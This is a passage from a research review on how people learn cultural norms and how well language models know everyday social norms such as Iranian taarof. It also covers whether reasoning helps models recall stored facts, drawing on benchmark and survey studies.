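*Field evidence for two paths to cross-cultural competence* (Bunce 2020) avoids self-ratings. Bunce, an anthropologist, worked with the Matsigenka, an indigenous people in the Peruvian Amazon, and with neighbouring Mestizo colonists. He asked members of both groups 14 questions about what was acceptable. One was about a man hired to prepare a field who stops at noon to visit a friend and finishes the job the next day. Bunce then asked 103 of them to guess how most people in each group had answered. This comes close to testing what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, since it asks people what others approve of. The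 answers may still differ from what people would do in practice.

The two groups had almost no exposure to each other through mass media, so they could learn each other's norms only through dealings such as school, trade and paid work, or from people who had had such dealings. Bunce found evidence that some people came to predict the other group's norms by adopting them, while others learned to predict them and kept their own. The second route matters for language models, because a model that advises a taxi rider has to predict what Iranians expect but doesn't have to share the custom. In both cases people learned through contact, and the study wasn't designed to show how much thinking about that contact had helped.

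### Learning norms from feedback

In *Metacognition fosters cultural learning*, Morris, Savani and Fincher (2019) tested whether reflection speeds up learning by giving people many simulated encounters in a new culture. In each encounter, participants made a choice and then learned whether it fitted the local norm.

Madan, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Reactivity and Sociocultural Learning*, reused the task from the first of these studies and describe it in detail. Singaporean students had to learn to decide as Americans do. In one encounter, a good friend wants to go out for all-you-can-eat Chinese food, but you would rather order pizza. The friend points out that the prices are about the same and that the Chinese food is healthier. A student who chose not to go along saw "WRONG -100" in red for two seconds before the next encounter began. The 50 encounters were all different.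 Going along was correct in 48% of them, so always going along would do no better than chance.

The task is harder than it looks, since the 59 students in the pilot study averaged 55.1% correct when guessing would have given about 50%. The task is also only a rough stand-in for learning a norm like taarof, because other American students set the correct answers by rating whether giving way would have good or bad consequences for the person who gave way. Their ratings show what Americans think is wise, but not necessarily what they would reproach someone for.

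In the first three studies by Morris and colleagues, people with a stronger habit of reflecting on their own thinking learned the local norms faster. This held in simple and complex situations, including when the feedback was unreliable. In the third study, the researchers also measured surprise, as a sign that people were noticing their errors, and found that it statistically accounted for the link between reflectiveness and faster learning. Morris and colleagues conclude that the reflective participants benefited from a largely implicit process of noticing errors and adjusting to them, which differs considerably from reasoning out the norms of the new culture.

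Reflective people may differ from others in many ways, so the last two studies, in which the researchers varied the prompts, are more informative. In the fourth, prompts to reflect sped up learning when they came after a mistake but not after a correct choice. In the fifth, people learned faster with a prompt that merely gave them a break than with one that told them to reason explicitly. This fits with the experiments in which giving reasons harmed judgment, although here the people were still learning. The benefit seems to have come from having a moment to take in a mistake.

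Madan and colleagues found that people who react strongly to stress also learn faster from this kind of feedback. In the pilot, students genetically prone to strong stress reactions went from about 50% to over 60% correct across the 50 encounters, while the others did not improve. A sample of 59 is very small for a genetic study, but the pattern recurred when the researchers measured the stress hormone cortisol, and again when they used a questionnaire. The researchers suggest that these people work harder to avoid being wrong because it bothers them more. Stress reactivity similarly predicted how well people learned a comparable non-social rule, so the advantage probably isn't specific to manners. In both the pilot and the cortisol study, participants as a whole did not improve significantly after 50 rounds of feedback, so even a clear signal after every choice doesn't guarantee that people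 will learn.

### Reasoning ability and pattern recognition

If newcomers learned norms by reasoning, better reasoners should learn them faster. Savani and colleagues tested this in seven studies (*Experiential learning of cultural norms*, 2022). They distinguished explicit aptitude, such as reasoning ability, from implicit aptitude, the ability to pick up patterns without trying.

In the first three studies, participants decided whether to comply with requests from a foreign culture and received feedback on what a majority of locals thought appropriate. Participants with greater implicit aptitude improved more, but those with greater reasoning ability did not.

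The next three studies used greetings, and included conditions that make it hard to reason:

- *Multiple cues*: the right greeting depended on several features of the situation, which makes it harder to test one hypothesis at a time.
- *Inconsistent feedback*: a correct greeting didn't always earn a good response, so a single result could mislead anyone who was testing a rule.
- *Subliminal feedback*: the response appeared too briefly for people to notice it consciously, which left them nothing to reason about.

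Implicit aptitude predicted learning especially well under these conditions. It predicted learning less well in the seventh study, where feedback came late, which makes it harder to link a response to the choice that caused it. Savani and colleagues argue that real encounters abroad resemble the conditions that favour implicit learning, because the cues are complex and reactions are fleeting and inconsistent but immediate.

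In MIT Sloan's *New research suggests that employees with high implicit aptitude learn new cultural norms faster* (2022), the researchers say that explicit instruction may play a limited role in learning norms, and that expatriate employees would do better to eat and socialise with locals. That goes further than their evidence. All seven studies had people learn by trial and error, so they don't show how it compares with being told. One sentence from a friend could save the foreign taxi rider many rides spent studying drivers' faces. The studies do suggest that when nobody states the norm, reasoning well is not much of a substitute for absorbing patterns well.

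### Conscious compensation in autism

Autism involves lifelong differences in social communication, and many autistic people find it hard to tell at a glance what someone thinks or expects. Some spend years working it out deliberately. They rehearse conversations, learn rules about eye contact, or use context to figure out whether a remark was a joke. Livingston and Happé (2017), in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, call this compensation. They distinguish shallow strategies, such as laughing when others laugh, from deep ones, which give the person another way to understand what others mean.

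Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2019), in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, looked for compensation in 136 autistic adolescents. They tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend, and had examiners rate each adolescent's social behaviour in a structured session. Some did badly on the tests but showed few difficulties in the session. These high compensators had higher IQs and better executive function, which includes planning and self-control, than those who did equally badly on the tests but struggled in the session too. Among adolescents who did well on the tests, those who struggled in the session and those who didn't showed no such difference in IQ or executive function.

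General reasoning therefore seems to help most where the more intuitive ability is weak, which is the pattern the test of substitution requires. Savani and colleagues found that reasoning ability didn't help people learn norms. One likely reason for the difference is that their participants had one series of quick trials, while the adolescents had spent years building their rules and correcting them when they failed. However, Livingston and colleagues took all their measurements at one stage of life, so they couldn't show that reasoning had caused the better behaviour.

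Compensation has drawbacks, and the high compensators reported more anxiety. In *Putting on My Best Normal*, Hull, Petrides and colleagues (2017) asked 92 autistic adults about camouflaging, which includes compensating and hiding autistic traits. Many described it as exhausting and said they needed time alone to recover. A conversation can also move on before someone has worked out what the last remark meant. Shallow strategies transfer poorly to new situations. For example, the rule "laugh when the others laugh" doesn't help someone who has to respond first.

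Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2009), in *Mindblind Eyes*, offered some evidence that deliberate understanding doesn't become automatic. They studied adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis now included under autism. These adults could say where a person with a mistaken belief would look for an object, but unlike non-autistic adults, they didn't look there in anticipation. Other laboratories have since had trouble reproducing anticipatory looking even in non-autistic people, so the result is tentative.

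Many autistic people object to describing all this as making up for a deficit. Damian Milton (2012), an autistic sociologist, argues in *On the ontological status of autism* that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, but only autistic people have to do the extra work. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) tested the idea of mutual misunderstanding in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* by having people pass a story along a chain. Autistic chains preserved as much detail as non-autistic ones, and mixed chains lost more. In a larger study of 311 people by Crompton and colleagues (2025), mixed chains did as well as the others. That weakens the evidence for a mismatch between the groups, but it does not support the idea that autistic people are worse at communicating in general.

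If Milton is right, an autistic person in a mostly non-autistic office and the consultant in Tehran are both reasoning about norms that the people around them learned in another way. Few would call the consultant's ignorance of taarof a disorder. On this view, the research on compensation shows that deliberate reasoning can help someone a great deal among people whose expectations don't come naturally to them, but that it takes a lot of effort.

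### Two kinds of process

People therefore seem to learn norms partly by absorbing patterns and partly by thinking about them. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2022) offers a theory of how the two fit together. It responds to Sripada and Stich's (2006) view that people are born with mental mechanisms specifically for norms. In their account, one mechanism detects a norm and works out its content, and another stores it as a rule and motivates people to obey it and to punish those who don't.

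Heyes objects that it's unclear what a rule is when nobody has written it down or said it aloud. She prefers to start from how people comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them. In her view, this behaviour depends on implicit and explicit processes with different origins. The implicit ones are inherited, have many other functions and exist in many species. The explicit ones are specific to norms, and children build them from their abilities to reason and to think about other minds, through interaction with the people around them.

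She presents this as a framework for future tests and doesn't claim to have shown it is right. The stress experiments fit it reasonably well, because the same sensitivity to error helped with both social and non-social rules.

On this theory, people learn from others how to reason about norms. A Persian speaker who stops to think about an offer of tea considers who is senior, who is hosting and who offered first, because other people taught her that these things matter. A foreigner could reason just as carefully about the wrong things. Language models may have learned much of this explicit reasoning, because people write a lot about one another's manners. But if a model has learned which considerations matter in Iran, it already has part of the social knowledge that its reasoning was supposed to replace.

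### What carries over to language models

In all the norm-learning experiments, people received feedback on their choices. Morris and colleagues found that reflection helped after mistakes, and they attributed reflective people's advantage to surprise at being wrong. A model answering a single question about a taxi ride gets no feedback from the driver. It may reconsider its first answer in its reasoning trace, but it does so with the same weights and prompt. These experiments are therefore poor evidence that thinking before answering would teach a model a norm it lacks.

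The benefit of an undirected pause is only superficially similar to the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that meaningless filler raised a model's accuracy on factual questions, because the people in the experiment had just received new information during the task and the model had not.

A model can get feedback in other ways. If the user reports that the driver looked hurt, the model can use that for the rest of the conversation. It may also be able to learn norms by watching a group. Developers can provide feedback during training, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues did when they trained a small model on taarof scenes. But training changes the weights, so the model then knows the norm and no longer needs reasoning to make up for not knowing it.

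Compensation in autism is a more encouraging comparison, although a model hasn't had the lifetime of other people's reactions that autistic people can learn from. A model isn't limited by fatigue in the same way, and it can usually take the time it needs in a written exchange. Unfamiliar situations remain a problem, because a rule that worked in a taxi may fail in a meeting.

Checking one's assumptions, the metacognitive part of cultural intelligence, should carry over better, since it can help a model make better use of knowledge it already has. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google, 2026) proposes its own definition of cultural intelligence for AI, made up of three capabilities. Cultural sensing is detecting that an answer depends on culture, as with whether to tip a driver in Japan. Cultural scoping is identifying which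 culture is relevant, perhaps from clues such as a user in the United States writing "flat" for an apartment. If the clues are insufficient, the model should acknowledge the ambiguity rather than default to Western customs. Cultural fluency is giving an answer that is accurate, reflects the variety within the culture, and suits the people concerned.

Thinking could plausibly help with sensing and scoping, because a reasoning trace gives the model room to work out whose customs apply. Fluency, however, depends on the cultural knowledge the model already has. Dev and colleagues define fluency as retrieving and applying cultural knowledge, whereas Earley and Ang's concept also covers acquiring it. Dev and colleagues also judge a model by its behaviour, not its internal reasoning, so a good score wouldn't show whether the model had recalled a norm or worked it out. A model could correctly recognise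 a taxi scene as Iranian and still have no knowledge of taarof. It might then be better for the model to tell the user it is unsure and suggest asking someone who lives there than to keep reasoning.

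## Which social norms do language models already know?

A model that has learned nothing about taarof, the Iranian custom of ritual politeness, can't recall it, however long it reasons. Researchers look for such gaps by comparing models' judgments of manners with people's. They have found few gaps in models' knowledge of everyday behaviour in the United States.

### Everyday norms in the United States

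*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as singing, belching and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each of 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and every scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average American rating for each scenario, using up to two decimals and without comment. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

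The researchers scored both people and models by mean absolute error, the average distance from the group's average rating. For example, Americans gave reading in church an average of 6.43, so a participant who answered 8 was 1.57 points off. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was off by an average of 0.68 points across all the scenarios, closer than any of the 555 participants. Participants could only give whole numbers, so the researchers also scored the models with their estimates rounded. After rounding, GPT-4.5 beat 553 participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of them, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

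GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, had the lowest error. GPT-5's estimates tracked people's ratings slightly more closely, accounting for 91% of the variation against 89% for GPT-4.5, but they were further off on average. A model can evidently identify which acts people consider worse without accurately estimating how much worse people find them.

One objection is that the models predicted an average rating, while each person gave their own. Someone who thinks reading in church deserves a 9 hasn't made a mistake, but the scoring counts that rating as an error of 2.57 points. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is a person's estimate of a shared standard rather than a personal preference, so people were in effect predicting the consensus too. This is partly right, since people can find swearing on a bus inappropriate and still enjoy it. But people also disagree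 about what is appropriate, and the reply treats all such disagreement as error.

The same four researchers addressed the objection more directly in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), where they asked 320 people to estimate the average themselves. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the models' advantage didn't come just from the different instructions, although this is a weaker result than outperforming everyone. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each act were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked about a population average.

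*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt et al., 2024) tested five chatbots on a standard test of how to behave in social situations. Three did better than the 276 people who took it.

None of this shows that models will behave well. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in a blog post on the 2025 study, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), warns against confusing knowing norms with being inclined to follow them.

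### Errors that models share

GPT-4.5's largest errors give some idea of what a model can miss even in a well-documented society. The table shows how far each model's rating was from people's average in five of these scenarios. A minus sign means the model rated the act as less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
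| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns and scripture, while three of the models interpreted it as being absorbed in a private book. The same explanation would fit reading in class. If so, the models probably failed to apply relevant knowledge to a three-word description rather than lacking a norm, since any of them could explain that congregations read from hymn books.

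The researchers also suggest that such errors may mark a limit on what a system can learn from text alone. The waving error is poor evidence for this, because only GPT-4.5 made it. The two cinema errors are better evidence, because all four models made them. Films and novels may show people kissing in cinemas more often than real audiences would tolerate. "Mumbling" sounds like a fault, although it is the least disruptive way to speak during a film.

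Across all 555 scenarios, when one model rated an act too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. The follow-up found that averaging several models therefore helped little. People's errors were larger but differed from person to person, so averaging their estimates helped a great deal. Combinations of people and models did substantially better than either alone, so ordinary people can correct some of the models' errors even though they are individually worse at the task.

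### Differences between societies

English text covers American manners unusually well. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports a similar test on 90 societies. More than 25,000 people in those societies had rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations, and GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society.

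A model can get many of these averages roughly right by knowing what people nearly everywhere agree on, such as that laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. The researchers therefore looked at how well the models captured differences between societies. The models estimated these differences at less than half their real size. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given act. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33 depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

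The correlations varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behaviours that people might object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviour. That is plausible, since guidebooks warn tourists about kissing in public but rarely mention where it is odd to read a newspaper. The explanation is provisional, however, because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

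The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, but adjusting for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied removed most of this link. The link is therefore weak evidence that the models know less about poorer countries. When the prompt named no society, the answers most resembled the models' own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four. They weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the models default to their own estimate of American norms, which isn't quite accurate.

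The survey samples weren't representative, and about 70% of respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students and comparing its answers with students' ratings barely improved the match.

Eriksson and colleagues say that their results can't settle whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to use it. Asking in the local language helped modestly in the 16 societies where they tried it. But no model recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic, even though people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

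This study also didn't test the same model with and without thinking. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically thought for about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran without thinking. The two that thought had slightly higher correlations, but they are different models, so thinking may not explain the difference.

### Stored but not used

One way to look for unused knowledge is to give the model a hint. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* with SAGE, a benchmark of 4,530 questions built around Chinese and Spanish cultural concepts, such as the Chinese *yuan*, which they say shouldn't simply be equated with the Spanish *destino* (destiny). The questions describe a scene without naming the concept. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.41 out of 1. Scores generally rose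 when the prompt included a one-sentence definition, and were usually highest with a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it. The gain alone doesn't show this, because an explanation can also supply knowledge the model lacked. SAGE is also a poor guide to little-documented cultures, since Chinese and Spanish are among the most widely written languages.

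Five language models tested by Gohari Sadr and colleagues followed taarof, an Iranian custom of ritual politeness, more often in Persian than in English. In English, they gave the expected reply in only 34–42% of the scenes that call for taarof, about as often as 11 non-Iranian participants (42.3%) and less often than people of Iranian heritage (60.0%). With the same scenes in Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, which closed about 70% of the gap to native speakers. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25, and two small models gained 11 to 13.

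The larger models therefore already had in their weights much of the knowledge of taarof that they seemed to lack. A researcher who tested one of them only in English and then turned thinking on could have wrongly credited an improvement to reasoning rather than recall.

Llama 3, one of the small models, also improved from 37.2% to 57.6% when its prompt included 12 worked examples. Gohari Sadr and colleagues take this as a sign of latent knowledge, but the model could have learned the pattern from the examples. The hints in SAGE raise the same doubt.

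Scenes where taarof would be out of place are much less informative. The models got 76–93% of them right in English, but a model with no knowledge of taarof could do well on them by always being direct. General politeness is also a poor indicator of whether a model knows taarof. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only about 42% of its replies were right in the scenes that call for taarof.

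The models did best on scenes about gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for refusing a gift at first. They did worst on making requests and responding to compliments. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) attributes the models' weakness to training mostly on text in languages other than Persian, and points out that taarof is only one narrow practice. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well know more about taarof.

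### What happens after a breach

Even for the United States, models have less knowledge of how people react when someone breaks a norm. Bicchieri, who holds that the expectation of punishment helps sustain a norm, helped test this knowledge in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 450 everyday breaches from a collection of situations that people had posted online, and asked 871 Americans and six models how observers would feel and what they would and should do. The observer could be a close friend or relative, a more distant acquaintance such as a co-worker, or a stranger.

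People mostly expected restraint from observers with no standing to intervene. "Do nothing" made up 22% of their answers for close friends and relatives, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers, while direct confrontation fell from 35% to 8% over the same range. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, and were less accurate for more distant observers. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models chose gossip less often and confrontation more often, whereas people still favoured restraint. The models also underestimated how often someone close to the offender would feel shame or guilt on the offender's behalf.

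GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated how wrong the acts were much as people did, so these errors didn't come from misjudging the acts themselves. GPT-5.2 made them even on a high reasoning setting, but without a run with reasoning off, we can't tell whether reasoning reduced them.

Rai and colleagues suggest that training text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance. People write about the colleague who confronted someone for taking credit for another person's work, but have little reason to write about the ten who noticed and let it pass. The researchers mention other possible causes, including training that rewards decisive answers, and their study doesn't distinguish between them. Their raters also predicted reactions rather than reporting ones they had seen. People tend to overestimate how often others will enforce norms, so the models may be even further from real behaviour than from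 the raters' answers.

### How a benchmark can hide what a model knows

A low score on a test of cultural norms may reflect the test as much as the model. NormAd-ETI, a widely used benchmark, contains 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model answers yes, no or neither to whether someone's behaviour is acceptable. The prompt includes either the relevant rule, a country with an abstract value, or only the name of a country. Accuracy falls as the prompt gives less information, which looks like evidence that models don't know the countries' rules.

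Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, found that much of the fall instead comes from stories whose correct answer depends on a rule missing from the prompt. In about 30% of the stories, the correct answer is "neither" because the benchmark's creators paired the story with an unrelated rule. In one, a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly. A model given the rule can work out that it doesn't apply, but a model given only a country name can't. The prompt for this story also names the wrong country, Peru instead of Austria. A model that answers "yes", because thanking a host is good manners, gets no credit.

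Singh and colleagues ran seven models on the benchmark and averaged the results:

| Share correct | Rule shown | Country and value shown | Only country shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 78% | 61% | 55% |
| Stories where the answer is "neither" | 47% | 14% | 5% |
| Stories where the answer is yes or no | 92% | 82% | 76% |

Accuracy drops by about 24 points overall, but by 16 on the stories that do test knowledge of a country's etiquette. Results also vary widely between models. Given only a country, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly accepted 96% of the acceptable acts and rejected 91% of the breaches, so it seems to have learned most of these rules. GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran without thinking, accepted 97% of the acceptable acts but rejected only 62% of the breaches. It too often accepted an act because it was friendly.

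Gemini's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak correlations across 90 societies, because the two tests draw on different kinds of norms. NormAd-ETI takes its rules from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide that explains national customs to outsiders. The survey covers behaviour such as talking and eating, including differences between societies that people may not have thought worth explaining.

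### Which norms are likely to be missing

A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a norm. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews studies, mostly of older models, in which moral and social judgments changed when researchers slightly reworded a question or translated it. Before concluding that a model lacks a norm, a researcher should at least check that the prompt contains enough information to determine the answer, and try several wordings and the language of the people concerned with thinking off. By this standard, the difference between Algerian and Saudi norms is a fair candidate for missing knowledge, but much of taarof is not.

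Language models are least likely to know norms that people seldom write down, such as when it is acceptable to talk or when to leave a stranger alone. They may also miss local norms for a similar reason. If models can't tell the customs of two Arabic-speaking countries apart, they are unlikely to know how customs differ between two towns, and the habits of a single office may not appear in any text.

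Models should also cover cultures with little written text badly, but the evidence for this is indirect. Persian has a large literature, and the surveys cover whole societies with enough internet access to take part. Interviewers visited in person in only two countries. The smallest and least documented cultures are largely missing from both the tests and the training data.

A model can't have learned a custom that arose after its training ended. Older text may also outweigh newer text about a custom that has changed. All four models in the 90-society study rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, and an earlier report on the same survey had concluded that everyday norms were becoming more permissive. The models might reflect older, stricter norms, but the respondents' average age was 28, so the models might equally be closer to the views of the respondents' parents.

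Norms like these are also hard to test, because a benchmark needs an answer key. The easiest source is a published guide, which is probably in the models' training data. Asking people directly avoids this problem, but the 90-society survey needed 125 sites and 41 translated questionnaires to cover 15 behaviours.

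## Does thinking help a model recall norms it has already learned?

Suppose a model advises a visitor to Iran to accept a gift she should have refused. If the model learned the custom in training but didn't recall it when answering, thinking might help. There is good evidence that thinking often helps models recall facts, but much less that it helps them recall norms, and most of the case for norms depends on how closely they resemble facts.

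### Stored but out of reach

Calderon and colleagues compare missing knowledge to an empty shelf and unreachable knowledge to a lost key. A wrong answer doesn't show which of the two is the cause, so they tested separately whether the model had encoded each fact, using the passage that leads up to it. The model continued the passage eight times and answered a question about the missing item eight times. The fact counted as encoded if more than half of the answers to either task were right. It counted as known if more than half of the answers to each of four ordinary questions were right.

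A fact therefore counts as encoded if the model succeeds once, but it doesn't count as known if the model fails even once. This fits ordinary usage, since we wouldn't say that someone knows a fact if she can state it only with the page in front of her. But it also widens the gap between encoding and knowledge, because a model that reliably answers three of the four questions is judged not to know the fact, just like a model that answers none. In the larger models, 40–50% of the facts that didn't count as known were missed only on the reverse questions, such as which band first played at a given club.

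Asking the four questions with thinking off and then on sorts the facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Do the weights hold the fact? | Known with thinking off? | Known with thinking on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

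The "usually" is there because a few facts that a model knew with thinking off became unknown with it on.

Larger models encode more facts, but they don't necessarily get better at recalling the facts they've encoded. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, recall failures made up a growing share of the errors, and they peaked at 33% of all facts even with thinking on. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking cut the share of facts that the models couldn't recall from 26–34% to 11–12%.

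### Which facts thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Thinking added about 20 percentage points for the least visited pages and 11 for the most visited. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them.

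The result for reverse questions may matter for manners. An article on taarof names the custom and then describes how people behave. A traveller who has never heard the name has to describe the behaviour, so her question reverses the order in which the model probably learned the custom. For facts, the link is often intact even in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. If customs work the same way, thinking should be especially useful for the questions outsiders ask, but nobody has established that they do.

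Thinking helps models even with questions that take no reasoning, such as where Oasis played their first show. Calderon and colleagues favour recall as the explanation, mainly because it is the simpler one when a question calls for no deduction. Thinking might instead make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck, but that would not explain why models trained to think became more consistently right. The model might also derive the answer from other things it knows about the band. This is harder to rule out, because a model that lacks one fact about a band may lack the related facts too, in which case derivation would also work better for encoded facts.

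These results don't hold for every kind of thinking. When the researchers prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently. GPT-4.1, which also had no special training in reasoning, improved modestly on both measures. Prompting a model without such training to reason step by step may therefore do little for its recall, although these models also differ from the others in ways besides training in reasoning.

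### Extra computation

Thinking might only make a model settle more often on an answer that it would sometimes have given anyway. To see whether it does more than that, Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers to each question and used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer is independently right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

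Suppose that thinking raises p from 0.1% to 2%. The difference is hard to notice in a single try, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 tries (pass@100) rises from about 10% to 87%. In the three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, the gap between scores with thinking on and off persisted and often widened as k grew. If thinking only favoured answers that were already fairly likely, the scores would have converged, because 100 tries would produce those answers in either mode. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three, gained most, and its score at high k nearly doubled on one set of questions.

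Pass@k is an imperfect measure here because a model that guesses more widely will also find more right answers in 100 tries. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking makes answers more consistent, which eases this concern somewhat, as does the rise in accuracy on single answers. The gains also don't seem to come from breaking hard questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, take only one step. Thinking didn't clearly help more on the rest, though there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

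The experiment with the repeated filler "Let me think." showed that part of the gain came from computation alone. The filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. The model does some calculation for every token it reads or writes, and it can apparently use the calculations done over the filler to work towards an answer. Studies of earlier models found no such benefit unless the models had been trained to use filler.

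In one of their examples, the model had to say when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking off, it answered 2019. With thinking on, it wrote a trace that only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run, but then it correctly answered 2018. Filler of the same length as the trace also led to 2018, while a single "Let me think." did not.

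On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the filler was about 2,048 tokens long, then declined at 4,096 and beyond. No length of filler helped as much as a real reasoning trace, so what the model writes matters too.

### Related facts

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts in the traces also led the model to the answer. They call this factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept makes it easier for people to recall related ones.

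To test this, the researchers had a language model list the facts in each trace and remove any that came from the question. Because a trace that contains the answer will help, they also removed statements that gave either the correct answer or the answer the tested model went on to give. They then gave the tested model the remaining facts, either in place of its trace or in the prompt with thinking off. For comparison, they gave it meaningless text of about the same length. In both set-ups, the model did considerably better with the facts than with the meaningless text. On EntityQuestions, it did as well with a short list of facts in place of its trace as with full thinking.

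In one case, the researchers asked the model who the tenth king of Nepal was. With thinking off, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. Its reasoning trace listed the kings in order. The researchers removed the tenth entry and gave the model the rest of the list, again with thinking off, and it correctly answered Birendra. When given meaningless text instead of the list, it named the seventh king. This case is unusually favourable because an ordered list gives the model a sequence to continue.

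Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained models to write such connecting facts. A model was given a question and a few related facts that weren't enough to answer it, and added more facts of its own. A second model, whose weights stayed fixed, then answered using the longer list, and the first model was rewarded if the answer was right. With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, the second model averaged 31.3% on three sets of multi-step questions, compared with 24.4% without the additions. A language model classified more than half of the added facts as ones that direct questions hadn't brought out. This is a less clean test of priming than the one by Gekhman and colleagues, because the first model was rewarded for any addition that led to the right answer, including one that simply contained it. Still, the result suggests that developers can train models to recall more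 of what they have learned.

### Invented facts

A model that recalls related facts while thinking can also produce false ones. For their web-search audit, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question and excluded those with no facts or with facts that the search couldn't confirm or refute. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

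Hard questions could explain much of this gap, since a model that knows little about a subject will probably get both the background and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared good and bad traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. The gap shrank but didn't disappear. This doesn't prove that the invented fact caused the wrong answer, because an earlier mistake in the same attempt may have led to both. Planting a false fact in an otherwise sound trace would test this more directly.

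The audit also suggested a way to raise accuracy, by preferring traces with sound facts. The researchers estimated how well this would work:

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that mention facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that mention only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

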